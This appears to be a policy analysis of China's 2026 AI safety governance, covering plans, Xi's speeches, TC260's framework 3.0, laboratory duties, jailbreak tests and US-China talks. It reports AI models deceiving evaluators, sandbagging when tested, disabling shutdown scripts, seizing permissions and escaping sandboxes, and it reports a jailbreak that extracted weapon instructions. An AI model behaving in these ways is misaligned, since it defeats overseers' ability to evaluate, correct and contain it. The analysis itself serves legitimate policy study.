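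Chapter 14 of the Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, goes further in one respect by promising a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system". It also promises stronger algorithm registration and security assessment. The full lifecycle would include training, whereas the CAC's filing duty begins at launch, so an official who wanted to regulate training could cite this phrase. However, the only harms the passage names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, and it doesn't set a date or put a ministry in charge.

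None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI safety, although the binding ones cover grain and energy security. A provincial leader can therefore do little about AI safety without missing a national target for it.

In Chinese law, "emergency response" covers prevention and preparation as well as the reaction to an accident. The national emergency plan of February 2025 groups AI incidents with earthquakes and epidemics. Regulators could therefore present compulsory tests as emergency preparation. Legislators amended the Emergency Response Law in November 2026, but Xinhua's report didn't connect the change with AI.

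#### Xi's two speeches in January 2026

Xi gave two easily confused speeches in January 2026, one to senior officials at the Central Party School on the 20th and one to the Politburo on the 30th. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi had issued a warning at the Politburo session while discussing future technologies in general.

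The official summary of that session, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, expresses little alarm. The session was about future industries, and most of the summary is about achieving breakthroughs faster. Near the end, Xi asks officials to balance development and security and guard against "related risks", but the Chinese word for losing control, *shikong* (失控), doesn't appear. Xi may have said more than the summary includes, or Arcesati may have been thinking of the Party School speech. An official who read only the summary would not have learned which AI risks Xi feared.

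### Losing control, in Chinese and in English

Technical bodies have been much more open about the danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this openness to an AI safety framework that appeared in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Its drafters couldn't rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later, they added in the second version that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

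The third version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters work for TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they write that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond human prediction and control. They also list things that models may do now:

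- seize system permissions and outside resources without authorisation
- deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities
- refuse users' instructions

The committee backs this up with industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It wants research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

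Xi's Shanghai speech came two months before this version. In the Chinese text, his call for faster safeguards uses the word *shikong* ("loss of control"). The official English version never uses that phrase, but says AI should be "always under human control". This is a small difference, in that the English states a goal rather than a danger. An English equivalent was available, since TC260 used "preventing loss of control" in the English version of its own framework.

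Whoever prepared the English version may have thought the phrase would sound alarmist coming from a head of state. Chinese officials received the stronger text. If Xi's warning had been meant mainly to impress foreign audiences, the English version should have been the stronger one.

| Text | Date | Dangers it names | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo session on AI | April 2025 | "Unprecedented" risks, unspecified | Xi's instruction to officials |
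| AI Plus opinions | August 2025 | Black-box models, hallucinations, bias | National policy |
| Safety framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A leap in intelligence, self-copying, seeking power | Guidance |
| Politburo session on future industries | January 2026 | "Related risks" | Xi's instruction to officials |
| Five-Year Plan, chapter 14 | March 2026 | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | National plan |
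| Xi's Shanghai speech | July 2026 | Misuse; loss of control (in Chinese) | Xi's public position |
| Safety framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Self-improvement, deception of evaluators, escape from tests | Guidance |

The documents that describe the most serious dangers are the least binding. Officials have to carry out AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan, but the safety passages in both cover fairly ordinary harms. Xi has the authority to change this. His Shanghai speech comes closest to using that authority to address a danger from frontier AI, but he didn't tell any particular ministry to act.

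#### A clause that can justify speed

TC260 also left the order of priorities unclear. In a single sentence, it gives development and security equal weight, makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and calls preventing risk the starting point and ultimate aim of the work. A regulator could cite this sentence to justify restrictions, and a laboratory could cite it to oppose them. A ministry that wanted to avoid trouble would probably put innovation first, because that matches the other targets its officials have to meet.

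Because *anquan* means both safety and security, safety duties can also favor faster development. The committee lists foreign export controls that cut China off from chips and software among the safety risks in its framework, and the remedy for that risk is to develop Chinese chips faster. The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for much stronger AI security. One way to strengthen it is to use equally capable Chinese models to look for weaknesses first. Officials could therefore treat the safety duties in China's plans as a reason to speed up frontier training, and sincerely claim to be following them.

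### What a laboratory has to do

Suppose a Chinese laboratory set out in December 2026 to train a new frontier model and release it. Its main duties would be these:

- Training: it needs no licence, however much compute it uses. If it plans to offer the model to the public, it has to follow the rules on training data.
- Use in-house: the 2023 generative AI measures don't apply to models that it keeps from the public.
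- Public launch: it must file the model with the CAC and complete a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion.
- Open release: the government has begun to register the publication of model weights, for reasons that have more to do with exports than safety.
- Agents: guidelines from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave the final decision to the user.

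The agent guidelines come closest to addressing the dangers in TC260's framework, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. But they call for developers to improve safety without setting a level that an agent must reach. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors but don't require it.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes framework 3.0 as guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick. This gives it more weight than a voluntary code would have in many countries. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next model has good reason to follow a document produced under the CAC's guidance. The framework also advises model developers, so it applies before launch. However, regulators can hold a company to it only informally, and a laboratory that uses its strongest model in-house may not need any approval.

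The companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge promised to test their models for risks and be more open about safety, but they face no legal penalty for breaking the promise. China also has an AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. It can bring researchers together and speak for China abroad, but it has no power to stop a model's release. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took Xi's language in April 2025 as a sign that the association was gaining influence, but he still described the safety movement as a minority position in Chinese technology policy.

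No rule requires laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such a rule wouldn't threaten the adoption targets, so lock-in is a poor explanation for its absence. It seems more likely that the leadership doesn't yet consider it urgent, or that no ministry has made it a priority.

### How Chinese models do in safety tests

The SemiAnalysis review of 857 Chinese models is the broadest recent evidence on testing. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, or 95%, according to China Economic Review. The 2024 pledge evidently hasn't made such disclosure routine.

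In late 2025, researchers at the China Media Project tested DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a well-known trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Within about five minutes, the models had given them instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt with one of the same prompts. According to DeepSeek's own technical papers, its model fails against such tricks at up to three times the rate of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

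These tests were informal and used models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence about the safeguards on Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. The China Media Project also contrasts its five minutes with the seven hours that the UK's AI Security Institute needed to break some models. Seven hours was the top of the institute's range, and the models were anonymous, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between China and everyone else. Still, companies that can train a chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects hadn't fixed such an old vulnerability, most likely because the CAC checked for political content far more carefully.

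A more recent case involves a model's behaviour rather than its users'. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, during the Shanghai conference at which Xi spoke. In August the model bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the British institute. American models have done the same and worse. OpenAI's agents escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But a foreign government's institute reported the problem with Kimi after Moonshot had announced the model, and a Chinese test before release might have found it sooner.

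Chinese developers can answer the charge that their open models are reckless by pointing out that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. This benefit is real, but someone else could still strip the safeguards from the same weights, and a developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

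### Readings of the 2026 change

Specialists who followed the Shanghai speech agree that Xi gave safety more prominence than before, but they disagree about why and what would follow. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also thought Beijing wasn't ready to give up open-source AI, because its popularity abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

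Less than five months later, Schaefer's forecast looks about half right. The government proposed export controls that would cover sending models abroad, and some companies have registered their open releases. TC260 published its new framework, with stricter advice on using open models. In November the NDRC promised safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to Caixin (chapter 14). But by early December no agency had announced a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities, and the measures that had moved fastest also protect valuable technology.

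Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu argues that when Chinese models lagged behind, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and regulated their applications instead. As the models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to engage with other countries' fears, partly because a government that wants to lead has to be credible on safety. This fits the idea that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong. It also suggests that the ambition to lead could favour some restraint, although a commitment to reach a certain rank usually works against it.

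Lu cites Xi's call for an early-warning system as evidence of a change, but Xi had made the same call in April 2025, and both the State Council and the planners had repeated it since. Lu's other evidence, the references to "inherent" risks and to losing control, is stronger. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether Beijing will act on it.

Arcesati doubts that the leadership is worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. "Control" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, from political control to a preference for domestic technology. She accepts that the mention of inherent risks might reflect a fear of flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggests to her that the Party worries more broadly about preserving human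 judgement and power. A leader with that worry might limit how far officials, teachers or doctors rely on AI but see no need to limit the training of AI models.

Framework 3.0 was published after Arcesati wrote, and it resolves part of her doubt. In it, TC260 lists inadequate "safety alignment" during training as a flaw and describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Some advisers to China's regulators clearly understand alignment as foreign safety researchers do. It is much harder to know whether Xi and the Politburo share their concern, and Arcesati's caution about the leadership still seems right.

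The China Media Project is the most sceptical. In an article written before the speech, its researcher Alex Colville argues that Beijing values AI above all as a way to raise China's standing in the world. He points out that an official commentary on framework 2.0 listed international trust among the framework's purposes, since trust would help Chinese AI expand abroad. He expects "China first, not safety first" when safety conflicts with national strategy.

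Concern for its image would explain why Beijing has published frameworks, founded an international organisation and spoken at summits. A government with that motive would put less effort into closing loopholes that few people notice. But a government that had only recently begun to worry, and whose regulators lacked experience with frontier dangers, might act in much the same way for a year or two. Measures that bring no prestige, such as compulsory tests whose results stay secret, would help distinguish real worry from concern for image. The stronger Chinese wording of Xi's speech is slight evidence that image isn't the only motive.

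Colville's view that Xi's promises on open source made a reversal "an impossibility" now looks too strong. DeepSeek and the state have both added steps before an open release, even though Xi repeated his support for open source in Shanghai. Officials have narrowed the commitment without renouncing it, and they could do the same with others if they wanted restraint badly enough.

### The talks with Washington

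Beijing has also presented its position on safety to the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to begin a new round of AI safety talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held the first dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi told Trump that month that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

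The most concrete result so far is a channel for dealing with AI incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported on 26 September. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments haven't said who will staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. Both countries can use the channel and keep training as fast as before, so it isn't a form of restraint. It could still make restraint easier later, because governments that have shared information about accidents would have a better idea of what a limit should prevent.

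Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) was more hopeful, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Both reports can be true, because a president can dislike global rules and still accept a bilateral understanding. But "minimum guardrails" could mean almost anything until the governments define them. Washington had also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, which can't have made Beijing more willing to slow down.

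Five days later, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the talks take up the more demanding subject of what developers must do before they release a system. China's numerical targets and its ambition to lead would not stand in the way of tests that both countries adopted. If Washington offered such tests and Beijing refused them, the Five-Year Plan would probably not be the reason.
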